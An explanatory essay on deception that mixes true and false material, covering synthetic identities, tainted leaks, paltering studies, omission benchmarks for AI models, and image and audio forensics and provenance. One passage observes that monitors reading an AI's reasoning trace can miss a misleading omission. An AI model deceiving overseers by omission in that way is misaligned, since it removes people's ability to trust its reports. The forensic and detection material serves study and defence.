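The most important limit is that a match shows only that the three details belong to the same person, not that the applicant is that person. Global HR's *Consent Based SSN Verifications*, a help page about the older service, states that the service doesn't verify anyone's identity. Experts interviewed by the Federal Reserve in 2020 expected fraudsters to respond by returning to ordinary identity theft, using a real person's name, Social Security number and date of birth with the fraudster's own phone number and address. The service would miss this because it doesn't check the phone number or address. Lenders can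 also check who owns the phone number, and switching already puts the fraudster at a disadvantage because there is now a real victim who may complain.

Lenders also make joint checks that don't depend on an official record. They look for a 40-year-old whose credit file is six months old, or several names that share one Social Security number. But a short credit file can be innocent, since immigrants and people who have recently left prison often have one too. Fraudsters also learn what lenders look for. Timoney says synthetic people typically had no parents on record, which gave them away until fraudsters began to supply parents.

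### The tainted leaks of 2016

Disinformation investigators make a similar argument about stolen documents. A reporter who looks into a leaked mailbox will find real people and meetings in it, and may then trust a forged page from the same source. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017), a report from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uses the term "tainted leak" for false information planted in a larger set of authentic stolen material. Its main case concerns David Satter, an American journalist whom Russia banned in 2013.

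In October 2016 Satter received emails that imitated a security warning from Google. He followed a link in one and entered his password on a fake login page, and the hackers stole his email. On 22 October CyberBerkut, a group that describes itself as pro-Russian hacktivists, published several of his documents. Most had no visible changes. The exception was a report he had written for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, about an investigative reporting project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

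The original report listed 14 articles on various subjects, all from Radio Liberty. The published version added ten from other outlets, mostly about the wealth of people close to Vladimir Putin. Several were by Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner. The forgers also removed references to Radio Liberty and changed dates and numbers to fit the longer list. These changes made a modest project at one radio station look like a secret foreign campaign that paid journalists across Russia to attack the government.

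Almost all the added articles were real, and a reporter who looked them up would have found them with the right authors and subjects. The lie was that they belonged on Satter's list, and only checking the articles and the list together could expose it. Ten of the 24 articles on the list, about 42%, had been added, so the signal was not weak for anyone who knew what the project had published.

The altered report also mentioned an article by another journalist, due to appear two or three days after the leak. Hulcoop and colleagues thought the forgers might have learned of it through surveillance, but they found no evidence that it ever appeared, so the forgers may have invented it or guessed wrongly.

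The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of more than 20 reports meant to discredit Putin, a number taken from the forgery. The agency's sources described a CIA plot to start a revolution. Other Russian-language outlets reported that Satter had commissioned the articles by Navalny's foundation.

Satter exposed the forgery by giving the Citizen Lab his original report, which the researchers compared line by line with the published version. CyberBerkut had posted the report as screenshots, so there was no file metadata to examine. The Citizen Lab published its analysis in May 2017, seven months after the leak. The researchers found strong circumstantial evidence of a Russian government role but couldn't conclusively link the theft or the forgery to any agency.

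They also examined an earlier case, from November 2015, in which CyberBerkut published documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a network of grant-making organisations that also funds the Citizen Lab. Somebody had added Navalny's foundation to a budget and two other documents, so that it appeared to receive the network's money. This time the victim didn't have to come forward first, because another website, DC Leaks, later released unaltered copies of the same files. *Foreign Policy* noticed the differences in August 2016, and the Citizen Lab confirmed them against originals from the foundations' staff. The forgers had made small mistakes, such as putting a sum of money in a column meant for dates, but the published evidence of forgery came from comparing the two sets of files.

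### The burden on the victim

Satter was able and willing to release his original. Hulcoop and colleagues point out that other victims may not be, especially if the forgers choose a sensitive document. A victim can dismiss a complete fabrication with a flat denial, but to prove that one paragraph of a stolen document is false, they have to show what the original contained, which confirms that the rest is authentic.

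People whom the forgery accuses can be in an even weaker position. Navalny had no original to produce in either case, because the hackers had stolen the documents from other people. Someone in his position knows the claims about him are false but can't tell which other parts of the document are real, and has to rely on the owner to release the original.

The delay also helps the forger, because a check that eventually exposes the forgery may come too late to undo its effect. In an interview with Just Security, John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab described tainted leaks as quick to gain attention and slow to disprove. He added that they don't have to convince anyone, because readers only need to think the claims might be true.

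However, mixing can also reduce trust in the true parts. Shortly before the 2017 French presidential election, somebody published files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign quickly announced that some were fake, and the French electoral authority advised the media not to pass the files on. Campaign staff later claimed to have planted some of the fakes themselves to waste the intruders' time. Hulcoop and colleagues think the campaign's warning made many journalists less eager to report what they found. The campaign didn't have to identify each forgery to cast doubt on the whole collection.

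Before email, Soviet intelligence already released embarrassing material about opponents, a practice known as kompromat, and spread forged documents and other falsehoods, known as dezinformatsiya. Hulcoop and colleagues describe publishing Satter's real email as roughly kompromat and altering it as dezinformatsiya. They consider the combination of forgery and computer hacking new. Hacking can give a forger a whole mailbox of authentic material to work with.

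### Whether the true parts make the difference

The leaks are weaker support for this view than they first appear, because it isn't clear that RIA Novosti or the other outlets tried to check the material. They might have repeated the story just as readily if CyberBerkut had invented the whole report. Hulcoop and colleagues suggest that the surrounding documents could help a forgery survive scrutiny by reporters, but they don't report testing this. An experiment could give journalists the same forged page either among genuine documents or among other forgeries, and measure how often they reject it.

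Synthetic identities are better evidence, because lenders do check applicants. The analytics company ID Analytics found that conventional fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. But companies had built those models to catch ordinary identity theft, just as the speech detectors that did badly on mixed recordings had been trained only on wholly synthetic ones. The Federal Reserve also describes a credit union's machine-learning fraud detection tool that flagged about 85% of synthetic applications in early tests. Neither figure comes with a false alarm rate or separates identities built around a real number from entirely invented ones.

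That distinction matters because much of the usual explanation also applies to wholly invented identities. Fraud using one also leaves no victim to complain, and the identity can build up the same credit record and leave behind the same bad debt. A real Social Security number gives the fraudster an advantage only if the lender checks that it exists but not whom it belongs to. That advantage may have shrunk since 2011, when the SSA began assigning numbers at random. Before then, the first three digits depended on geography and the numbers followed a predictable order, so a lender had a better chance of spotting an invented one.

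Ordinary identity theft shows that using more true details doesn't always make a deceiver safer. A thief who uses a real name, number and date of birth with his own address has a false share of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the applicant who took only a child's number. The thief is more likely to pass the SSA's check, but victims usually expose him sooner, because the real details he uses belong to someone who may open the next bill.

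## The view that there may be no false statement to find

A synthetic identity always has a false part, and a bank with the right records can find it. But when the employee files her hotel bill and leaves out the refund, nothing she files is false. Comparing her receipts won't expose her, because the bill is consistent with the rest. Programs that check an AI's answers one statement at a time face the same problem, as do monitors reading a reasoning trace that leaves out something important.

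### How a true statement misleads

In January 1998 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his answer true, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce paltering, the active use of true statements to mislead. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, in which the deceiver silently lets someone keep a false belief.

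Paltering works because listeners infer more than a speaker says, usually with good reason. In another of the paper's examples, a negotiator expects flat sales next year. When someone asks about them, he says sales have grown consistently for ten years. The listener assumes he is answering her question. Past growth answers it only if it is a guide to next year, so she concludes that he expects more growth. He never said that, and an auditor who checked the last ten years of accounts would find that what he did say was true.

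Selection can mislead even a listener who thinks statistically. Suppose a shop's sales rose in six of the last 12 months and fell in the other six, and the owner gives a buyer the true figures for only the six good months. Six months picked at random would all be good only 1 time in 924, so a buyer who takes the owner's six for a random sample will conclude that sales nearly always rise. A buyer who knows that the owner left out any bad months learns only that at least six months were good.

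### Experiments on paltering

In their most direct test, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play the owner of land worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and whose plans were commercial. When the student asked about those plans, the buyer told the truth, falsely said they were residential, or paltered, starting with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

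| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant, though with only 80 students the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

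So the misleading truth deceived people about as well as an outright lie. The experiment doesn't show that palters are harder to catch, because the sellers couldn't check either answer. The difficulty would depend on the check. A seller who looked up the company's past projects would have found that the palter was true, while one who obtained its plans for the site would have exposed both the palter and the lie. More simply, a seller who noticed that the answer was about earlier properties rather than this one could have asked again.

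Paltering also seems to be common. Of 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. But people may admit to paltering more readily than to lying because it seems less dishonest to them.

Another reason for caution about the 52% figure is that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation into her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies any misconduct, as Byrne reports in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the executives' answers but not the data for the other seven studies. The fourth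 did not know. Todd Rogers has posted the executives' data online.

Another experiment by Rogers and colleagues suggests that people will give up money to avoid telling an outright lie. 550 people were asked to imagine selling an unreliable car. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter, a true but misleading statement, about how well the car drove. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus, and the palter only 60%. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

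Palterers judge their own honesty more generously than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned the truth. Paltering didn't clearly raise profits, either. Palterers made about 16% more than honest buyers when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations ended without one, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest. When the researchers included the failed negotiations, average profits were almost identical.

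### The Facebook vaccine study

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied misleading truths on a much larger scale in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They asked how much stories on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. That effect depends on how persuasive each story is and how many people see it.

They measured persuasion in two online experiments with 18,725 participants in total, as Allen noted in a 2025 talk on the work, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes both experiments. In the first, 8,603 people reported their vaccination intentions before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one debunked item lowered intentions by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but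 the effect varied widely from item to item.

The second experiment used 90 widely shared vaccine articles and 10,122 participants. A separate group rated how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and how harmful it made the vaccine seem. Only the harm rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines did more damage on average, but whether a headline was false made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that rating.

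Allen and her co-authors then used ratings from the public and language-processing software to predict how 13,206 vaccine-related links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021 would affect vaccination intentions. They combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, they estimated that links flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

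The flagged links were more persuasive per view, so the gap comes from the number of views. The flagged links had 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. If effects add up in proportion to views, the unflagged sceptical links must have had more than 400 million views. One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Its headline began, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine." The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

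Much of the unflagged material was ordinary news that was not written to deceive, so the study measures what fact-checking misses rather than how people deceive. It also doesn't compare mixed deception with fabrication, because fact-checkers had rated some of the flagged links as out of context or as a mixture of true and false. Allen (2024), in *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, describes the unflagged sceptical material as factually accurate. But she also says that fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of misinformation, so some of the unflagged material may have contained falsehoods that nobody checked.

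The audience for flagged links was also small partly because Facebook showed links to fewer people once they were flagged. Without fact-checkers, the gap might have been much smaller. The researchers estimate that roughly 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged sceptical links. That estimate is based on what people said they intended to do, not on vaccination records.

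### Real photographs with false captions

Checking the picture of vegan food on an otherwise empty Texas shelf for edits would reveal nothing wrong, because the only falsehood was the claim that it showed pandemic panic buying. If someone had posted it in March 2020 with the caption "Nobody wants the vegan food", readers would have drawn the same conclusion from a post that contained no false statement.

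Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, describes several collections of such images that researchers use to test detectors. One, NewsCLIPpings, includes photographs paired with captions that don't fit them. A detector may catch these by comparing the photograph with the caption, but that won't work on the Texas photograph, because panic buying does leave shelves empty. The checker has to find out where and when someone took the picture. A method called COVE tries to reconstruct this original context before judging the caption.

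### Omissions in headlines and public statements

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI models can recognise a misleading omission. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) present MM-Misleading, a set of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Half give an impression that the full article doesn't support. The models see both the preview and the article, so they only have to recognise that the missing information matters. Some of the results on 1,000 test previews follow, converted into detection and false alarm rates.

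| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

The "Thinking" models reason step by step before they answer. The small Qwen model caught many more misleading previews with reasoning than without, but it also wrongly flagged about six times as many honest ones. In the large Qwen models, reasoning only added false alarms. Li and colleagues made OMGuard by training the small Qwen model on the other 5,000 previews to judge omissions and explain them.

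Noticing an omission seems to be harder than repairing it. When Li and colleagues told four of the models what was misleading about a headline, the models rewrote it successfully 86% of the time on average, using at most three extra words. When the models had to find the problem themselves, they succeeded 41% of the time. In 67% of the misleading test cases, the main problem was missing background.

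The real task is probably harder than the benchmark, because Li and colleagues kept only the previews that two AI models labelled the same way, which removed the most ambiguous cases. The benchmark also contains no wholly false items, so it can't show whether omissions are harder to detect than fabrications.

Yi's benchmark contains 2,216 public statements from 2019 to 2025 that fact-checkers had investigated, nearly all of them misleading. One post gave correct figures for changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden but left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. Readers would conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it.

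Of the statements whose method of misleading Yi could identify, 25% relied on an unsupported inference, 23% on exaggeration, and 18% on omission or selective presentation. Only 16% relied on fabrication or alteration. Like the Reuters Institute's figures, these shares depend on what fact-checkers chose to investigate.

Five AI models then had to name how each statement misled, using the statement and a short description of its context but no evidence. Yi gave each model an F1 score from 0 to 1 for each category. Claude Fable 5 did best overall, with 0.634 for fabrication or alteration and 0.463 for omission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.521 and 0.276. Omission was harder than fabrication or alteration for four of the five models, and the exception, Qwen3-VL-8B, did badly on both.

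The two categories are about the same size, so rarity is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the first category combines wholesale fabrications with altered material, and a model could recognise that a statement was misleading but give the wrong reason. The results are consistent with omissions being harder to spot, but they don't isolate that effect.

The models were much better at predicting what a reader would conclude. Between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the meaning of the reference answer. This suggests that fact-checkers can check misleading truths by writing down what readers will probably conclude and testing that instead. The post about poverty contains no false figure, but a fact-checker can investigate whether Trump's policies reduced poverty. The fact-checker still needs evidence from outside the post.

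### Bias or deception

Much of this material may not be deceptive. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Watts himself calls the kind of information he studied on Facebook "merely biased". Every news report leaves something out, and a rule against misleading truths would require somebody to decide which omissions matter. The doctor's death was real news, and while officials were still investigating it, nobody could be sure that readers who suspected the vaccine were wrong.

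The benchmark results suggest that automated policing would flag many honest news previews. If 50 of every 1,000 previews were misleading, then at the rates in the table, Qwen3-VL-235B would catch 38 of them but also flag 38 honest ones. OMGuard would catch 44 but flag 152 honest ones.

The objection is right that a headline that misleads by accident is not deception. It applies less to the buyers in the negotiation experiments, who knew what the sellers would conclude and wanted them to conclude it. But an honest person and a deceiver can use the same true words, so to tell them apart a checker needs to know what the speaker knew and wanted, which the words may not reveal.

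But correcting a misleading impression doesn't require proving intent or removing the story. Allen says the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Adding the number would have given readers a much more accurate impression.

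## The opposing view: mixing leaves evidence that pure invention does not

The accountant can catch the employee's altered hotel bill by checking the hotel's own copy or noticing a digit in the wrong typeface. Her 48 genuine receipts also show the accountant what her paperwork normally looks like. Her colleague's receipts are all generated, so the accountant has no originals to find, no alterations to spot, and no genuine receipts to compare them with.

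Invention can also be exposed. The accountant can ring the colleague's hotel and learn that he never stayed there. But that works only if somebody keeps complete records. Nobody keeps a complete record of people's conversations, so this kind of check can't disprove an invented one.

### Finding the original

On 22 January 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and civil rights activist, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St. Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of her walking calmly in front of an agent. About half an hour later the White House posted a version in which she was sobbing and her skin looked darker. The agent was in exactly the same position in both images, according to The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026).

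Anyone could put the two pictures side by side and see the change. Automatic checks were less consistent. The Times used Resemble.AI, a commercial detector, which classified Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the other. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* describes a test with SynthID, Google's system for adding and detecting hidden watermarks in AI-made images. The first check indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one indicated that it was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy.

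Comparison with an original also exposed an altered picture that circulated on X on 19 November 2026, in which a Chinese official towered over Vladimir Putin on his arrival in China. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Huge Height Difference Between Vladimir Putin And Chinese Official* (2026) traced it to a photograph on the Kremlin's website that showed a smaller difference. The Kremlin may have an interest in how tall Putin looks, but a Getty Images photograph showed a smaller difference too. Two AI detectors rated the altered picture 99.9% and 99% likely to contain AI-generated content, so a checker without the original would probably also have caught it.

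A checker who has the original image can usually detect even a small alteration by subtracting one version from the other, which cancels the genuine parts and leaves the alteration. In practice, the genuine parts don't cancel perfectly because websites recompress images, which slightly changes many pixels.

A wholly invented picture offers no such comparison. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, investigated pictures that appeared to show President Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. Two easily found detectors classified them as real, one of them as "93% real". A hidden watermark from OpenAI's image tools exposed them, but it would not have been there if the pictures had come from a tool that doesn't add one.

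Comparing two versions shows that they differ, but not which came first. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes three versions of a video of the Greek politician Yanis Varoufakis, who raises his middle finger to Germany in one and keeps his arm down in another. Software that looks for duplicated footage showed that the arm-down version was a forgery, made with footage copied from another video and reversed. The software couldn't identify which of the other two was genuine, because the part that differed was too small. With the arrest photograph, the times of the two posts helped settle the question.

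### Using the genuine part as a reference

A checker who has no original can compare the suspicious part with the rest of the item. This helps most when honest items differ a lot. In the earlier example of the program that scores receipts, genuine receipts average 0 and false ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose some employees have bad phone cameras, so the average scores of honest reports also vary with a standard deviation of 1. A report of 100 false receipts then scores only about 2 standard deviations above the typical honest report. At a 5% false alarm rate, the program catches about 64% of such reports.

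Now suppose that only ten of the 100 receipts are false. The program can compare those ten with the other 90, and because a bad camera affects both groups equally, its effect cancels out. The false group scores higher by 6 standard deviations, so the program catches nearly every mixed report. To do this, it must be given the ten receipts to compare or be able to scan for them. This reverses the earlier result, where mixed reports were harder to catch.

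Forensic analysts make a similar comparison with the noise in photographs. Manufacturing flaws cause each pixel of a camera's sensor to record slightly too much or too little light, always by the same fraction. The resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), differs from sensor to sensor and works as a fingerprint. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, set out the standard method:

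1. The analyst collects photographs from the camera, in their case 20 per phone, and runs each through a filter that removes noise. Subtracting the filtered picture *D* from the photograph leaves a residual *R*, which contains the fingerprint, random noise and some traces of the scene.
2. A pixel that records too much light by a fraction *K* leaves a residual of about *KD*, so each photograph gives a rough estimate of *K*, namely *R*/*D*. The analyst combines the estimates as Σ*RD*/Σ*D*², an average that gives more weight to photographs in which the pixel was bright. The random noise mostly averages out.
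3. The analyst extracts the residual of the suspicious photograph and measures how strongly it correlates with the fingerprint.

To find an alteration, the analyst repeats the last step for one region at a time. In an example from Verdoliva, the correlation is low around a telephone booth, which suggests that someone altered that part of the picture. The method can catch any kind of alteration because it looks for the absence of the camera's pattern rather than for traces of a particular editing tool. But the pattern is faint, and leftover detail from the scene can easily obscure it and cause false alarms.

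The analyst also needs the camera or many of its pictures. For a collection of pictures from unknown cameras, the method in *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) first groups them by their residuals to get a fingerprint from each group.

With only one photograph, the analyst can look for other differences between the suspicious region and its surroundings. JPEG compression, for example, processes a picture in small blocks, which leaves a faint grid. An object pasted from another JPEG brings its own grid, which usually doesn't line up with the first. Verdoliva shows that compressing the picture slightly or shrinking it to 90% of its size, as social networks commonly do, made methods that use this kind of evidence much less accurate, though those that look for unusual noise were less affected.

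*Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the technology, claims that editing an image always leaves statistical and physical inconsistencies. Even if that is true, the inconsistencies have to survive until somebody looks for them.

Modern phones make sensor fingerprints harder to use because they process pictures so heavily that phones of the same model share a pattern, which can hide each phone's own pattern. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports that such shared patterns cause false matches on several Samsung models. Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones at a false alarm rate of 5%. For iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running one version of Apple's software, the standard score linked only 11% of photographs to the phone that took them. When the researchers subtracted the average score for other phones of the same model and software, the share rose to 94%. Across all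 eight groups of phones, the corrected score linked between 44% and 94% of photographs to the right phone.

The fingerprint therefore survives, but the researchers don't consider their method ready for real cases. They had at most six phones in each group, and the corrected score assumes that the right phone is among the candidates. They also matched whole photographs, but a small altered region has far fewer pixels to analyze.

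AI editing can also destroy the reference. Inpainting replaces a chosen region of a real image with generated content, but common tools compress and rebuild the whole picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that this removes the sensor fingerprint everywhere, even in parts that look untouched. An analyst can then tell that the photograph was altered but not where. When the researchers copied the real pixels back around the edited region, the fingerprint returned there exactly, and older forensic methods no longer caught the edit. In principle, someone with the camera's fingerprint could still look for the one region where it is missing.

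### Finding a join in a recording

In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) test whether neighbouring segments of a recording came from the same source, without needing a camera fingerprint or anything like it. They first train a neural network to recognise which speech generator made a recording, so it learns to turn a segment into a list of numbers describing the traces a generator leaves. A second network compares the lists for two segments and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

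To check a recording, the program compares two adjacent half-second segments, moves forward by a twentieth of a second and compares again. It then smooths the scores and looks for dips. A dip suggests a join between two sources, and the program judges the whole recording by the deepest one.

This method can catch only mixed deception, because if a single generator made the whole recording, every segment should match the next, with no dip to find. It does not need spliced recordings for training, unlike the best detectors that Zhang and colleagues built.

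So far, however, it works only moderately well. In tests on real recordings with synthetic segments spliced in, its AUROC was 0.80 for generators included in its training and 0.69 for others. These figures measure how well it distinguishes mixed recordings from genuine ones. Negroni and colleagues did not compare mixed recordings with wholly synthetic ones. Some of the fake segments lasted only a few milliseconds, so a half-second window containing one would have been almost entirely real speech.

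### Why "AI or not" fails on edited photographs

On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph of his father and himself watching a football game on television. Viewers spotted garbled lettering and distorted family photographs in the background, according to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026). OpenAI's public checking tool, announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), found a SynthID watermark. A note soon appeared under the post: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur a family picture for privacy, as quoted in Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*.

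The next day he posted what he called the original, with the family photographs blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found no watermark in that version, and a separate detector rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

The watermark could not support everything in the note. OpenAI explains on a help page that a watermark means one of its tools probably processed the image, but does not show whether the tool generated or edited it, or how much of the image the tool produced or changed. The missing watermark in the second version is not conclusive either, since cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable.

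Khanna's photograph and the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong are both real photographs that somebody partly altered. A label that says only "AI" doesn't distinguish between them. But blurring the family photographs didn't affect Khanna's claim that he had watched the game with his father, while adding tears to the arrest photograph changed what it appeared to show.

Stating what share of a picture is false instead wouldn't solve this, because a face can take up little of the picture and still determine its meaning. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, propose judging a picture against a specific claim and calling it synthetic only if AI materially changed what the claim is about.

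A simple label can also help deceivers. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who wants to discredit a real photograph. He uses AI to make one trivial edit, a checking tool reports that the picture contains AI, and people dismiss the whole picture. The report recommends that checking tools show where the edits are and, if possible, a small copy of the picture before the edits.

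### Signed edit histories

Content Credentials are designed to carry this kind of information. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The record includes a code calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if someone later alters the protected contents. Altering the record itself makes the signature invalid.

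A complete Content Credentials record could have shown readers which parts of Khanna's photograph AI had changed. But these records are voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record therefore does not show whether a picture is genuine. Huamani (2026) reports in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* that Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, predicted in January 2026 that the system would not be in wide use for at least another year.

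A valid record doesn't prove that the picture is truthful, either. It can leave out an edit that no program recorded, and Young and colleagues point out that a signer can put any claim in it. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

In April 2026 Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published a security analysis which concluded that people should not yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence. They found several problems:

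- **Revoked signatures can still pass.** A user had shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- **Places and times can be false.** The researchers changed the location stored in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning. The standard lets cameras leave such data outside the protected part of the file, so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers could also replace the timestamp that is supposed to show when someone signed a file.
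- **Records expire.** An image from an Arizona government pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

False places and times are a particular problem for mislabelled photographs, such as the one of the Texas shop shelf. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but that the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

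Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, are more hopeful. They propose adding a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, so that a checker can recover the record after an upload has removed it. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the record, the watermark and matching the image against a database. Only 20 justified high confidence, and those assume that a secure online service created and signed the file, which rules out ordinary cameras working offline.

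### Private originals and honest edits

Comparison doesn't help if nobody can get the original. Verdoliva gives the example of a forger who films a new video with a willing actor, then replaces the actor's face with the victim's. The video is mostly real, but only the forger has the unaltered version. In other cases the victim has the original but would have to give up some privacy to use it, as David Satter did when he released his report to the Citizen Lab. But Khanna's "original" still hid the family photographs, so the public had to take his word for what was behind the blocks.

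Honest edits also leave joins. Even in Noem's version of the arrest photograph, someone had blurred the agent's face. Young and colleagues add that some photo apps use AI to touch up pictures without the user realising. A checker who treated every join as a sign of deception would raise many false alarms. A join shows that a person or an app edited the picture, but the checker still has to judge whether the edit changes what people understand from it.

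The two deceptive pictures were also unusually easy to expose. A cabinet secretary had posted one original half an hour before the altered version appeared, and the Russian embassy in Washington had posted the other original two days before its altered version. If the only original had been on the forger's phone, fact-checkers might never have noticed the alteration, and there would be no case to describe. To measure how often originals come to light, researchers would need a sample of altered pictures chosen whether or not anyone had caught them, such as pictures the researchers altered and released themselves.

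## Images and recordings: are partial forgeries harder, or do detectors learn the wrong signal?

Suppose somebody uses AI to replace 4% of a genuine photograph. According to the dilution view, this should be harder to detect than a wholly generated picture, and harder still if the replaced part shrinks to 1%. The opposing view is that a detector can avoid this loss of accuracy by examining the picture region by region. Tests on photographs and recordings could settle the question only if the detectors respond to the generated part, and many respond to something else.

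### How a small edit changes the whole picture

The rebuilding that removes a camera's sensor fingerprint has three steps. An encoder network compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, a generator fills in the numbers for the chosen region, and a decoder turns the whole grid back into a picture. The compression keeps shapes and colours but loses much of the finest detail, so editing only the nose in a portrait also slightly changes the pixels around the eyes.

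*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports that 43% of the total change in an edited picture lay outside the region the tool was supposed to edit. Compressing and rebuilding a photograph, without generating anything new, reproduced 97% of the change in fine detail outside that region.

The false share of an image might be 0.04 when measured by the area someone chose to replace, but close to 1 when measured by the pixels the tool altered. A detector that recognises rebuilt pixels can catch a tiny edit as easily as a large one, but it hasn't identified which part is false.

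### Putting the real pixels back

The researchers tested this by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, a method they call Inpainting Exchange. The generated content inside the region stays the same, so a detector that recognises generated content should still flag the picture.

The study used 30,000 sets of three matching pictures: the original photograph, an ordinary edit of it, and the same edit with the original photograph restored around the edited area. The photographs showed faces, streets, indoor scenes and other subjects, and the edits came from three AI models. All the pictures went through the same JPEG compression, so detectors couldn't use differences in file format to tell them apart. The median edit covered about 4% of the picture.

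Some of the results follow. Each test used equal numbers of genuine and edited pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers tested Hive Moderation and Sightengine, which are commercial services, on 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary edits | Accuracy, surroundings restored | Detection rate, ordinary edits | Detection rate, surroundings restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
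| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
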